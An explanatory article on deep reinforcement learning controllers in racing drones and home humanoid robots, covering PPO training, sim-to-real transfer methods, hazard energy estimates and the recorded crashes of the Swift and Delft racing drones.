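# Deep reinforcement learning controllers in drones and home robots: safety evidence and standards for deployment

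## What a deep reinforcement learning controller is, and what safe deployment means

A deep reinforcement learning controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movement commands. It has learned to do this by trial and error, not from rules written by engineers. Nearly all of this training takes place in a simulator, where crashes damage no hardware, and engineers then copy the trained network onto a real machine.

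Deep reinforcement learning (RL) has advanced furthest in drones and legged robots. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions, as Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). *MonoRace* (2026), by Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that won a knockout tournament against three world-champion pilots in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Several makers of four-legged robots sell products whose walking depends partly on RL, according to Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024). Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots for homes and workplaces, also used RL to teach its robot to walk, as it describes in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*.

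A drone racing result measures speed in a hall with nobody on the track. It provides very little evidence about whether the same kind of controller is safe in a kitchen or over a street. Assessing that safety properly requires some terms from machine learning and safety engineering.

### How the controller learns

The *state* is the complete physical condition of the machine and its surroundings at one instant, including position, speed, battery voltage and wind. Every controller works from an *observation*, which is only the part of the state that its sensors and software can supply, errors included. The *action* is the command the controller sends in response. The *reward* is a number that the designers' formula assigns to each step. The *policy* is the function that maps observations to actions, which here is the neural network.

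Swift's observation, for example, is a list of 31 numbers. Fifteen give the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, twelve give the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone, and four repeat the previous action. State estimation software computes the estimates from noisy sensors, in Swift's case a camera and a motion sensor. The action is four numbers: total thrust and the desired rate of rotation about each of three axes. The list of observations contains no information about other drones or people. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift is unaware of its opponent, and further training on the same observation would not change this.

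The reward has four parts. The drone earns points for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view. A third term favours smooth commands, and a collision with a gate or the ground subtracts 5 points and ends the trial, so the drone also forfeits all the points it would have earned later. Because this total loss is finite, training settles on whatever level of crash risk earns the most points on average.

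Formally, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. In the notation of Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Infrastructure and Workflow for Quadrotor Deep Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, this is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over many trials with different starts and disturbances, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a crash 100 steps ahead weighs about 0.37 times as much as a crash now. The E matters for safety. J is an average, and a policy can have an excellent average while failing disastrously once in ten thousand trials.

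Most systems in this field find a good policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning it computes which direction to shift the network's weights to increase the expected reward.

1. Many simulated copies of the robot run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The policy draws its actions with some randomness, so different copies try different things.
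2. A second network, the value network, predicts how much discounted reward should follow from each situation. The gap between what followed and what the value network predicted is the action's *advantage*, A.
3. The algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so.
4. A limit stops any one round from going too far. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), typically with ε = 0.2, so the algorithm gains nothing by pushing ρ above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one.
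5. The updated policy collects fresh data, and the cycle repeats.

Without the clipping in step 4, training can ruin the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. On one task, the unclipped version ended up worse than the random policy it started from.

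Swift's training used 100 simulated drones in parallel and 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a single workstation. The engineers then discarded the value network and put only the policy network on the drone. The policy network is a few small tables of numbers, and a reviewer can't point to any line in them as the rule for avoiding a gate. The lack of readable rules causes much of the difficulty described in later sections.

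### Which layers of control the network replaces

Conventional robots divide control into layers, each of which passes a target to the layer below. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones, works this way, as its *Controller Diagrams* show. A position controller compares the drone's position with its target position and sets a target velocity. A velocity controller then sets a target acceleration, which the software converts into a thrust and a tilt. An attitude controller turns the tilt into a rate of rotation, a rate controller turns that rate into torques, and an allocation step divides the thrust and torques among the motors. Route and trajectory planning sit above these layers.

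The controllers in the chain are simple. A proportional (P) controller issues a command in proportion to the current error. A PID controller adds an integral term, which responds to accumulated error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer can directly calculate what either controller will do for any input.

Model predictive control (MPC) usually operates at a higher level, following a trajectory or partly planning one. It uses a mathematical model of the machine to find the best sequence of commands for a short period ahead, applies the beginning of that sequence, and repeats the calculation a moment later. The optimisation can include limits on thrust or position as explicit constraints. RL optimises the policy in advance, so in flight the controller only has to evaluate the network.

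RL can replace one of these layers or nearly all of them. The two racing drones differ mainly in how many of the lower control layers their networks replace.

| Layer in a racing drone | Conventional method | Swift | Delft drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route (order of gates) | Map or operator | Map | Map |
| Trajectory | Offline planner or MPC | Policy | Policy |
| Position, velocity, attitude | P and PID controllers | Policy | Policy |
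| Body rates | PID controller | PID controller | Policy |
| Motor commands | Fixed allocation | Fixed allocation | Policy |

In the Delft drone, a network with three layers of 64 neurons sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, with no conventional control loop in between to smooth out a bad command. It can take a motor from zero to full throttle in 2 milliseconds. Designs like this are moving into general-purpose autopilots. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) released a module, described in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, that runs a trained network in place of the whole PX4 chain. The documentation for PX4's *RAPTOR* describes a policy of only 2,084 parameters that has flown quadrotors (four-rotor drones) weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. PX4 labels that module experimental.

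The best evidence for giving up layers that engineers understand comes from Song, Romero and colleagues (2023). *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* compared an RL policy with two MPC-based controllers on the same real drone. With every controller pushed to the limit, RL completed 85% of its runs, while the MPC methods completed 50% and 0%. RL did better because it could optimise progress through the gates directly, without relying on a planned trajectory that became outdated when the real drone behaved differently from the model. When the researchers made RL follow the same fixed trajectory as MPC, under the same cost function, RL tracked it less accurately, so its advantage did not come from being a better optimiser.

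According to the same paper, the MPC method that scored 0% had finished every run in earlier work, once its operators capped its thrust. Its laps then averaged 6.12 seconds, against RL's 5.35. A delivery company would presumably accept the slower speed for that reliability. RL's lead may also not hold generally. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), a comparison on a quadrotor with a fixed arm, identifies widespread biases in earlier studies, which gave RL controllers better access than classical ones to the task's objective, tuning data and information about the path ahead. Any one of these advantages can make a comparison misleading.

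A home robot has a different stack, which runs from the task (unload the dishwasher) through the motion of arms and hands, then balance and contact with the floor, down to the torque in each joint. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three networks arranged in this order. System 2 interprets language and scenes and sets goals. System 1 turns camera images, touch and joint positions into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. System 0 keeps the robot upright while it follows those targets, and commands the joint actuators 1,000 times a second. System 0 is the only network that Figure says it trained with RL, using more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments and domain randomisation (varying the simulator's physical parameters so that the policy tolerates errors in those parameters). It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

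This fits a 2024 survey by Tang and colleagues, who found RL most mature in four-legged walking. Most commercial navigation systems still used classical planners, and the researchers attributed this to RL's weaknesses in safety, interpretability and generalisation. Humanoid robots have advanced quickly since then, but Helix 02 also uses RL near the bottom of its control stack, where commands come too fast for a person to step in.

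### Copying people, and learning after release

Some learned robot controllers are trained by imitation learning instead of RL. Engineers record demonstrations, often by having a person steer the robot remotely, and train a network to output what the demonstrator did in each situation. This requires no reward or trial and error. An RL policy may exploit a gap in the reward formula or a flaw in the simulator, so an assessor would want to examine both the formula and the simulator. An imitation policy may fail in a situation that nobody demonstrated, so the assessor would want to see the recordings.

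The boundary between RL and imitation learning is blurry in practice. System 0 counts as RL even though it used more than 1,000 hours of human movement data. The recordings supplied only the motions to follow, and the network had to learn by trial and error in simulation which actuator commands would reproduce them without a fall. RAPTOR is a mixed case, because PX4 describes it as an RL-based module but calls its training method "Meta-Imitation Learning".

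A more important distinction for safety is whether the policy can change after release. Engineers freeze most policies, so the weights stay fixed while the machine works. When Figure tested its later Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, it used one fixed version for each task, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. A policy that keeps learning would update its weights from what happens in the home. That might suit it better to one family's stairs and furniture, but earlier safety evidence would then describe a controller the robot no longer uses. Researchers have made robots learn on real hardware, though Tang and colleagues report that most of that work had reached only limited laboratory tests.

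Frozen weights can still be replaced. RAPTOR's weights are stored in a file on a memory card, and an operator can upload a new network without reinstalling the autopilot's software. This is convenient for developers, but it also means that a drone's controller can change while its product name stays the same. Test results therefore apply to a specific version of the weights rather than to the product.

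### Hazard, risk and how hard these machines hit

Safety engineers use a few ordinary words in narrow senses. A *hazard* is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a spinning propeller or a heavy robot standing upright. *Risk* combines how severe that harm would be with how probable it is. A heavy drone over an empty field is a serious hazard, but the risk is small because it is unlikely to hit anyone. The *operational domain* is the conditions in which the machine is meant to work, including the place, the weather, the people nearby and the payload. Any estimate of the probability of harm applies only to a particular operational domain. Swift's vision system, for instance, depends on the track looking as it did during training, and a change in lighting can make it fail.

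*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on protective functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limiter, working correctly when needed. Engineers rate these functions by how rarely they fail. Padding on a robot's arm also lowers risk, but it falls outside functional safety because it doesn't have to carry out an action to work.

Severity is the easier half of risk to estimate, because physics sets a scale for it. A drone of 1 kilogram flying at 20 metres per second carries kinetic energy of

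½mv² = ½ × 1 × 20² = 200 joules.

The same drone would have the same energy after losing power and falling about 20 metres, ignoring air resistance. The example is realistic, since the Delft racer weighs 966 grams and reached 28.23 metres per second, giving it a kinetic energy of about 385 joules.

For a humanoid the main energy store is height. A robot of 30 kilograms whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor releases, if it topples,

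mgh = 30 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 265 joules.

This is close to a real product, the home humanoid NEO, which its maker 1X lists at 66 pounds (30 kilograms) and 5 feet 6 inches tall. The energy calculated for the fall is a slight overestimate, because the centre of mass of a robot lying down is still some way off the floor, and not all of the energy would go into the person underneath. Even so, the fall involves roughly nine times as much energy as NEO walking into someone at its listed speed of 1.4 metres per second, when it carries about 29 joules. Balance control prevents such falls, and Figure uses RL for that layer in its own humanoid.

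The energy calculations show only that both machines carry enough energy for a control failure to matter. Injury also depends on which part of the body is hit, over what area and for how long. A small child under a falling robot faces a different risk from an adult beside it. Design can reduce the harm. 1X, for example, gives NEO a soft body and low-inertia drives.

Switching off is a poor remedy for some robots. A robot vacuum cleaner has a *passive safe state*, a condition in which it is harmless with its power off. A flying drone and a standing humanoid have none, so they fall if their power is cut.

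### Why "safe" describes the whole machine

A good policy can be part of a dangerous system, because harm comes from the machine, not the network. The Delft drone's network was probably the best gate-racing policy in the world at the time, but the controller that won the time trial crashed in two of its seven flights. Bahnam and colleagues traced both crashes to the accelerometer. Hard manoeuvres combined with vibration pushed the sensor past its limit of 16 g (sixteen times the acceleration of gravity), so the software's estimate of the drone's position drifted and the policy issued commands based on a false position. The fix changed the state estimation, not the network. In other flights, a camera cable bent under load and picked up electrical interference, which corrupted up to 75% of the images, and two of those flights ended in crashes. In a race with four autonomous drones on the track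 at once, the Delft drone flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other aircraft.

An unreliable controller can also be deployed safely if its surroundings or the rest of the system limit the harm it can do. A policy that crashes every tenth flight endangers no one in a netted arena with the people outside. For first flights with RAPTOR, PX4 advises putting the learned mode on a spring-loaded switch, so that the drone returns to its conventional stabilised mode as soon as the pilot lets go. The developers recommend the switch even though they report no crashes with the policy. Tang and colleagues describe a road test on 100 cars in which an RL policy set the cruising speed but hand-written thresholds bounded every command. Run-time assurance develops this idea into a full design, in which a trusted monitor can replace the learned controller's commands during operation.

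To be checkable, a claim that a policy is safe needs to name the machine and its weight, the version of the network's parameters, the top speed, the places and people the machine may be near, and what takes over when the network or a sensor fails. If any of these changes, the evidence may no longer apply, even if the network is identical.

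## How a controller trained in simulation is moved to a real machine

Reinforcement learning takes far more practice than a real robot could survive. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained drone racing policies for 100 million steps of 0.01 seconds each, or about eleven and a half days of continuous flying. The policies could not fly at all when training began. The simulator divided the flight time among 100 drones flying at once.

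The drawback is that the policy learns to control the simulator, not the robot. A simulator is a set of equations that approximates the machine and its surroundings. Where the equations are wrong, the policy may come to depend on the error. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, warn that a policy can score very well this way and then endanger the robot and anyone near it. The loss of performance on real hardware is the *sim-to-real gap*. With J as the expected total reward, the gap for a policy π is

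J(π in simulation) − J(π on the real machine)

Nobody can build a perfect simulator, but engineers can close the gap between simulation and the real machine by making the simulator more accurate, making the policy more tolerant of the simulator's errors, or both.

### What differs on hardware

Motors respond late. In a typical drone simulator, the propeller speed Ω follows the commanded speed according to

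dΩ/dt = (commanded speed − Ω) / τ

where τ is the motor's time constant. Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, measured τ at 50 milliseconds on a research drone of 40 grams. A propeller on that drone completes only 63% of a commanded change in speed in the first 50 milliseconds. Real motors also have dead zones and limits on how fast they can change speed, which this equation leaves out.

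Communication adds more delay. In *E2E-Fly*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of about 90 milliseconds when a ground computer ran the policy and sent commands by radio, and under 30 milliseconds when the computer was on board. A drone flying at 5 metres per second travels 45 centimetres in 90 milliseconds. If the simulator leaves out this delay, the real drone may oscillate rapidly or lose control.

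Battery voltage falls as the charge drains and dips further whenever the motors work hard, so the same command produces less thrust late in a flight. Aerodynamic forces are another problem. Gräfe and colleagues left them out of their model and found it adequate up to about 3 metres per second, but racing drones fly many times faster.

Sensor errors are also hard to simulate accurately. Simulators often add random noise of a constant size to each reading, but according to Aljalbout and colleagues, real errors depend on motion, temperature and lighting, and tend to persist from one moment to the next. A policy that copes with random noise may still fail when its position estimate drifts steadily to one side.

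For a home robot, contact and friction probably matter more than any of these. Real materials deform under pressure, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators usually model contact at only a few points with a simplified friction law, so a robot trained in simulation can lose its grip on a real object. People are even harder to simulate. Simulated humans mostly follow preset paths with a few basic reactions, and a policy can learn to exploit this limited behavior.

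The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues also lists safety mechanisms as a source of the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers often add virtual walls and similar limits only to the hardware, so the policy first encounters them there and may respond badly. The simulator should therefore include these limits too.

### Measuring the machine and choosing its commands

The most direct remedy is *system identification*, measuring the real machine and putting the results into the simulator. Sun and colleagues weighed their drones and used a digital model of every component to calculate the moments of inertia (resistance to changes in rotation) to within 10%. They ran a motor through its throttle range on a test stand, then recorded how it responded to a jump from 5% to 95% throttle. They found the delay by commanding a sudden rotation on both the real and the simulated drone and adjusting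 the simulation until the responses matched.

In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately a simulator's parameters need to be measured for a policy to be used on a real drone with no further training ("zero-shot"). With four measured parameters in the simulator, a small real drone followed a figure-eight with an average error of 0.028 metres. The researchers then set one parameter at a time 30% away from its measured value. They also tried varying a parameter during training (domain randomisation), around both the incorrect and the measured values.

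| Parameter | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, varied by ±30% | Measured, varied by ±30% | Measured, varied by ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Failed | Failed | 0.066 m | 0.041 m |
| Thrust coefficient | 0.107 m | 0.035 m | 0.050 m | 0.034 m |
| Inertia | 0.041 m | 0.046 m | 0.053 m | 0.036 m |
| Motor time constant | 0.036 m | 0.044 m | 0.057 m | 0.040 m |

Mass and thrust need accurate values, while large errors in inertia and motor lag matter little, at least on this task. Every entry is worse than 0.028 metres, so randomising a parameter the engineers had already measured well only made performance worse.

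Measuring a machine's parameters takes equipment and skilled time, and the results describe one machine in one configuration, so they easily go out of date. When Gräfe and colleagues fitted propeller guards to their 40-gram drone, the guards added 4 grams but nearly doubled its moment of inertia about the vertical axis. An owner who fits guards to protect people therefore changes the machine that the policy was trained to fly. Accurate measurements also can't make up for physics missing from the model's equations. Even with carefully fitted parameters, the model of this drone tracked real flight well for about 200 milliseconds and then drifted.

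Engineers can also reduce the gap by choosing which commands the network sends. In Swift and in the study by Chen and colleagues, a conventional PID controller still sets the motor commands and corrects some of the motors' errors. Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) also kept the conventional inner loops in *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy moved to a real drone without tuning and followed its path more closely than a PID outer loop did.

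The controller's commands also need to be smooth, because a policy in simulation can switch from full thrust to none in one step, which a real drone can't do. Chen and colleagues compared several ways to prevent this on a fast figure-eight. A reward that penalised the change from one command to the next gave an error of 0.051 metres, while clipping extreme commands gave 0.310 metres. Smoothing the policy's output with a filter failed at every speed they tried.

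### Varying the simulator on purpose

*Domain randomisation* accepts that some measurements will be wrong. For each simulated flight, the software draws new values for parameters such as mass or motor strength from ranges that the engineers have chosen. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[ J(π, ξ) ]

where ξ is the set of parameters drawn and E is the average over all draws. The method is cheap, since it needs no real flights. But the objective is still an average, so rare bad combinations of parameters barely affect it.

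Experiments by Ferede and colleagues at Delft show why engineers randomise parameters during training. They trained policies for a small racing drone with every parameter varied by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%, and flew each policy three times for 12 seconds. The policy trained without randomisation passed 46 gates in simulation but only 5 to 7 in reality. With 10% randomisation, the drone passed 38 or 39 real gates, against 46 in simulation. With 30%, it passed 37 real gates, against 41 in simulation, and flew more slowly.

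A developer who picked the policy with the highest simulated score would have picked the one that performed by far the worst on real hardware.

Too much randomisation also worsens performance. In hover tests by Gräfe and colleagues, the full randomisation ranges were ±10% for mass and ±20% for inertia, motor response and thrust, and balance and sensor alignment also varied. The drone's average distance from the target was 285 millimetres with no randomisation, 100 with half the ranges, 43 with the full ranges and 71 with one and a half times the ranges. With the drone's standard PID controller, it was 28 millimetres. At low randomisation, most of the error was vertical, and the drone stayed level even with no randomisation.

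In a Virginia Tech dissertation, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multirotor Flight Control* (2025), randomising motor and mass properties cut both position error and rocking in roll and pitch by 40–50%. Training on moving targets as well as hovering cut tracking error by about 75%. The best training recipe worked on drones with four, six and eight rotors.

In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, however, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) found that a randomised policy hovered less accurately than an ordinary one, with an error of 0.111 metres compared with 0.074. It oscillated so badly that they judged it unsafe to fly with a payload. Sun and colleagues report successful transfer without randomising the drone's physical parameters, but they do not say how many real flights succeeded or failed.

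These findings can be reconciled because the two teams randomised different things. The Delft team randomised properties that stay constant through a flight, as mass normally does. Saj and colleagues randomised outside forces of up to 0.1 newtons, about a third of their drone's weight, and the policy learned to overreact to small sensor errors. The results also depend on how well the engineers had measured the machine, as the table above shows. Randomisation helps most with parameters that are both important and uncertain, and engineers have to check its benefit on hardware each time.

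A more serious weakness of domain randomization is that it covers only the factors developers thought to vary, and only over the ranges they chose. When Ferede and colleagues tested policies trained for a small drone in a simulation of a larger one, even the policy trained with 30% variation crashed in 99.8% of flights, because the larger drone's parameters lay outside its training ranges. A policy trained on ranges wide enough for both drones flew both real drones, but more slowly.

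The same team also met a problem that none of its ranges covered. At high speed, propeller vibration overloaded the accelerometer, the same fault that crashed Delft's champion drone. The team fixed this by putting a pad of damping gel under the flight controller. A drone can also fail when the range does include the true value. In tests by Chen and colleagues, varying the incorrect mass by 30% brought the true mass within the range, but the drone still failed.

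Engineers can also randomise images by changing the lighting, backgrounds and appearance of objects. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) reported that a network trained on many simulated images coped better with changes in light and with visual distractions than one trained only on real data.

### Swift and models of the remaining error

Measurement and randomisation both leave some error. A *residual model* represents that error and is fitted to data from the real machine, then added to the simulator. The best-known drone to use one in flight is Swift, the Zurich racing drone.

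Swift's designers separated perception from the policy. One program estimates where the drone is by combining motion sensor readings with shifts in the camera image from frame to frame. This estimate drifts, especially when fast flight blurs the images. A separate neural network finds the corners of the gates in the image. Because the drone carries a map of the track, each detected gate provides an independent measurement of the drone's position, which a Kalman filter (a standard method for merging uncertain measurements) uses to correct the drift. The policy receives only the resulting numbers, not images. The engineers could therefore describe every failure of perception as an error in those numbers and did not have to simulate realistic pictures.

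In their simulator, Kaufmann and colleagues modelled the battery's voltage, fitted the aerodynamic forces to data from flights on the race track, and reproduced the quirks of the drone's PID controller closely enough to predict its motor commands to within 1%.

1. They trained a first policy in this simulator, without randomising the drone's physical properties.
2. They flew it on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in all. External motion-capture cameras supplied the policy with near-perfect positions, while the drone recorded what its own sensors would have reported.
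3. They compared the drone's own estimates with the motion-capture data to get the perception error, and the real accelerations with the simulated ones to get the dynamics error.
4. They fitted a model to each kind of error, added both to the simulator, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.
5. They flew the new policy using only the sensors on board.

The perception errors varied from run to run, so the team modelled them with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process uses a limited set of data points to produce a probability distribution over the smooth curves that could fit them. Swift's simulator used nine, one for each component of position, velocity and orientation. Drawing new curves from them exposed the policy to drift that built up gradually, as in flight, and differed each time.

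The dynamics errors were much more repeatable, so a simpler method, nearest-neighbour regression, was enough. It estimated the missing acceleration from the five recorded moments most similar to the current simulated one. The data set contained only 800 to 1,000 samples.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three alternatives: a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and model predictive control following a precomputed path. All four completed the track under ideal conditions. With either realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, none of the alternatives finished a lap, while Swift finished with slightly slower times.

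That result deserves somewhat less weight because the comparison took place in simulation, and the sensor errors came from the same model that Swift had trained on. The researchers acknowledge that their method had real data that the alternatives lacked. When they gave the alternatives the same model of sensor error, all of them got further round the track, but only Swift completed it reliably.

In the real races Swift won five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, and it set the fastest time by half a second. It lost ten of the 25 races, eight of them after a collision (four with the opponent and four with a gate) and two because it flew more slowly. The human champions could sometimes take off again after a crash and finish, but Swift's training never included crash recovery.

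The method's main limit is that its error models are specific to one setting, since Kaufmann and colleagues say that the errors depend on the environment, the drone, the track and the sensors. They suggest gathering data under varied lighting to make Swift less dependent on a constant visual environment. Each new setting would need more flights with an accurate external reference, which is practical in a hall with motion-capture cameras but hard in a customer's home. Another weakness is that nearest-neighbour regression always returns an answer, even when the five nearest recorded moments are little like the present one.

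### Policies that infer their conditions

A policy trained only with randomisation must use one way of flying that works for every drone in its range, while an adaptive policy estimates its current conditions from recent history and adjusts. Researchers developed one such method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, for legged robots, and Saj and colleagues applied the idea to a 31.5-gram drone.

One drone controller was first trained in simulation with six extra inputs, the true outside forces along three axes and the true turning moments about them. A real drone has no sensors for these, so a second network estimates the six numbers from the last 64 time steps of movement and motor signals. This network was trained on about 60,000 simulated flights. Three short real flights were enough to measure and subtract a constant error in its estimates. A running correction for altitude does the same job as the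 integral term in a PID controller.

The adaptive controller kept its hovering error between 0.024 and 0.030 metres with added payloads of 0 to 25% of the drone's mass, while the ordinary policy's error rose from 0.074 to 0.160 metres. The payload estimates were off by 3% to 7%, which did little harm.

However, a payload of 25% pulls down with about 0.08 newtons, which is within the ±0.1 newtons used in training, so the experiment didn't test forces beyond that range. The estimates were also unreliable during take-off, before the network had gathered enough history, and a similar lag could matter if a drone suddenly dropped its load. The method also assumes that all four motors respond alike. Saj and colleagues warn that uneven wear would make the estimates worse, and a machine keeps wearing after its safety tests.

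Giving a policy a history of past states and actions doesn't always help. Ferede and colleagues added this history to their racing policy's observations and found no clear improvement in simulation, even when they supplied the true physical parameters. They suspect that longer training or better tuning might change this. The Virginia Tech policies needed only the current state and the previous command.

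An adaptive policy can adjust its behavior while its weights stay frozen, but testers also have to check for failures in which the policy responds correctly to a wrong estimate.

### Training and checking on the machine itself

The most direct way to close the gap between simulation and reality is to continue training on the real robot. This removes the simulator's errors from the last stage of learning, but PPO randomly varies the robot's actions as it learns, and on a real machine each variation carries a risk. A real robot also needs extra sensors to score its performance and usually a person to put objects back in place after a collision, whereas a simulator can detect collisions exactly and reset the objects automatically.

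The amount of practice needed is another obstacle to training on the real robot. Swift's second round of training, often called fine-tuning, used 50 seconds of real flight and 20 million simulated steps, which would take more than two days of continuous flying at 100 steps per second. Using real data to correct the simulator requires far less flying, and a second round of correction barely changed Swift's behaviour. On-robot training makes most sense where simulation is poor, as with soft objects and contact, and where the robot moves too slowly or weakly to hurt anyone.

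A developer can catch some errors before the first free flight. Sun and colleagues run each policy in a second simulator with different physics, which exposes behavior that depends on the first simulator. The developer can then fly the real drone in an empty room while a computer feeds it images of virtual obstacles. This tests the policy with real motors, delays and air, and a collision with a virtual obstacle does no damage. It can't replace a test with real images, because the virtual images don't contain the real cameras' errors.

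### What a successful transfer is evidence of

A successful transfer shows that the policy can do the task on that machine, which many policies that look excellent in simulation can't. The experiments were too short to show much more. The Delft comparison used 36 seconds of real flight per policy, and the hover tests by Gräfe and colleagues lasted a few seconds each.

Most of these flights also did not test the perception part of the gap between simulation and reality. Ferede et al., Gräfe et al. and Chen et al. all used motion-capture cameras to locate their drones. Huang et al., who fly outdoors with onboard sensors, note that few groups attempt this and that inaccurate state estimation can make a simulation-trained policy fail outdoors.

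Published averages can also hide failures. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, some fast flights failed, and the reported error covers only the successful ones. Kaufmann and colleagues list 483 lap times for Swift, collected over a week, but only finished laps have times, so the list can't show how often the drone crashed.

The nearest figure to a failure rate is at least eight collisions in 25 races. It applies to one track, at racing speed, against a human opponent. An assessor can't use it to estimate how often the same drone would hit something at a quarter of the speed, in dim light or with a heavier camera.

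## How drones with learned controllers have performed and failed in real flight

The Delft drone that won in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 has one of the more detailed public flight records. It raced in a hall of 100 by 30 metres, through 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. Every team flew the same model of drone, with one cheap camera and a motion sensor, and the organisers banned external positioning systems. Swift's engineers had used motion capture to collect their training data, so Abu Dhabi was a harder test of perception.

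The Delft drone won the time trial and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, in the semi-final. The official results list no finishing time for any of the champions in their races against the drone, or for the drone itself in the final. The team's own flight counts are a better measure of how often the drone crashed than the tournament results are.

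### Fast networks and reliable ones

Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks for the event and named each after its best time in seconds. M17, which won the time trial, completed five of its seven flights. The slower M23 completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%).

The team trained M23 to fly cautiously. Its reward did not increase for progress faster than 10 metres per second. The simulated gates were 40 centimetres wide, compared with 55 for most of the gates M16 trained on, so M23 had to fly closer to the centre. The team also varied most of the physical parameters by 50%, a wider range than it used for M16.

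M23, which was tuned for reliability, was slower than the other networks but could still keep up with human champions, who finished other heats of the tournament in roughly 20 to 24 seconds.

Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of M23's failures to development or hardware problems. This counts in the network's favour, but a drone's safety depends on the whole machine.

### Why simulation predicted lap times but not crashes

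The team also flew each network 100 times in simulation, varying every physical parameter by up to 30%. Every network completed about 90% of those flights, and the average simulated times closely matched the real ones. Simulated crash rates predicted real crashes less well. M17 did about as well as the others in simulation but crashed in two of its seven real flights.

Bahnam and colleagues blame errors in vision-based state estimation, which their simulator does not reproduce accurately. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, says in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the team did not simulate vision during training, because the control network receives only an estimated state.

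Lap times depend mostly on thrust, drag and the path through the gates. The simulator modelled these well, and small errors average out over two laps. But one brief error can cause a crash, even if the network does exactly what it learned in training. The drone is about 30 centimetres wide, so even if it aims for the exact centre of a gate, it will hit the frame if its estimated position is off by more than about 60 centimetres.

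Seven flights are too few to prove this from the number of failures alone. A network with a true success rate of 90% would still fail at least twice in seven flights about 15% of the time. The flight logs are stronger evidence, because both of M17's crashes began with an overloaded accelerometer, and the simulator did not include an accelerometer.

The repair supports the same conclusion. The team's new software compared each accelerometer reading with the acceleration that a physics model of the drone predicted, and used the prediction if the two differed by more than 22 metres per second squared. With the same network, M17 completed two of four flights before this change and all three afterwards.

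A simulator that includes the policy's visual input may predict failures better. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a small vision-based policy that flew through three obstacle courses in a laboratory. It completed five of five flights on one course, five of six on another and four of six on the densest. Courses made up mainly of poles caused very few failures, while plants, screens and block towers lowered the success rate about as much as the simulator had predicted. The match could be partly luck, because there were only 17 real flights.

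A simulated crash rate is the easiest safety figure for a developer to produce, but it counts only failures whose causes are included in the simulator. Swift's engineers partly addressed this by adding recorded perception errors to their simulator. It would still lack faults that nobody has recorded, such as a cable that bends under load.

### Cameras and the software behind them

The Delft drone finished one run with half of its camera frames corrupted, because its software rejected apparent gate corners that did not fit the expected pattern. In a flight with 75% of the frames corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed one gate and hit the next. On another flight, the camera failed completely and the drone crashed.

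The camera was on a flexible mount, so impacts and repairs changed its angle. After each impact or repair, the team first flew the drone with one of its safer networks and used the images to recalculate the camera's angles. This is a sensible routine for any operator with both a fast and a cautious controller.

*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), a related design from the same laboratory, does not use the separate position estimate. Its policy receives a black-and-white image marking the gates and measurements of rotation and motor speed, and sends commands straight to the motors. The training is model-based, meaning that the system learns to predict what will happen next and trains on those predictions. The system also outputs estimates of position, speed and camera angle, which engineers can inspect after a failure.

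SkyDreamer flew 75 laps on three small tracks at up to 13 metres per second without a crash. On a larger track, where it reached 21 metres per second, it completed five of six flights.

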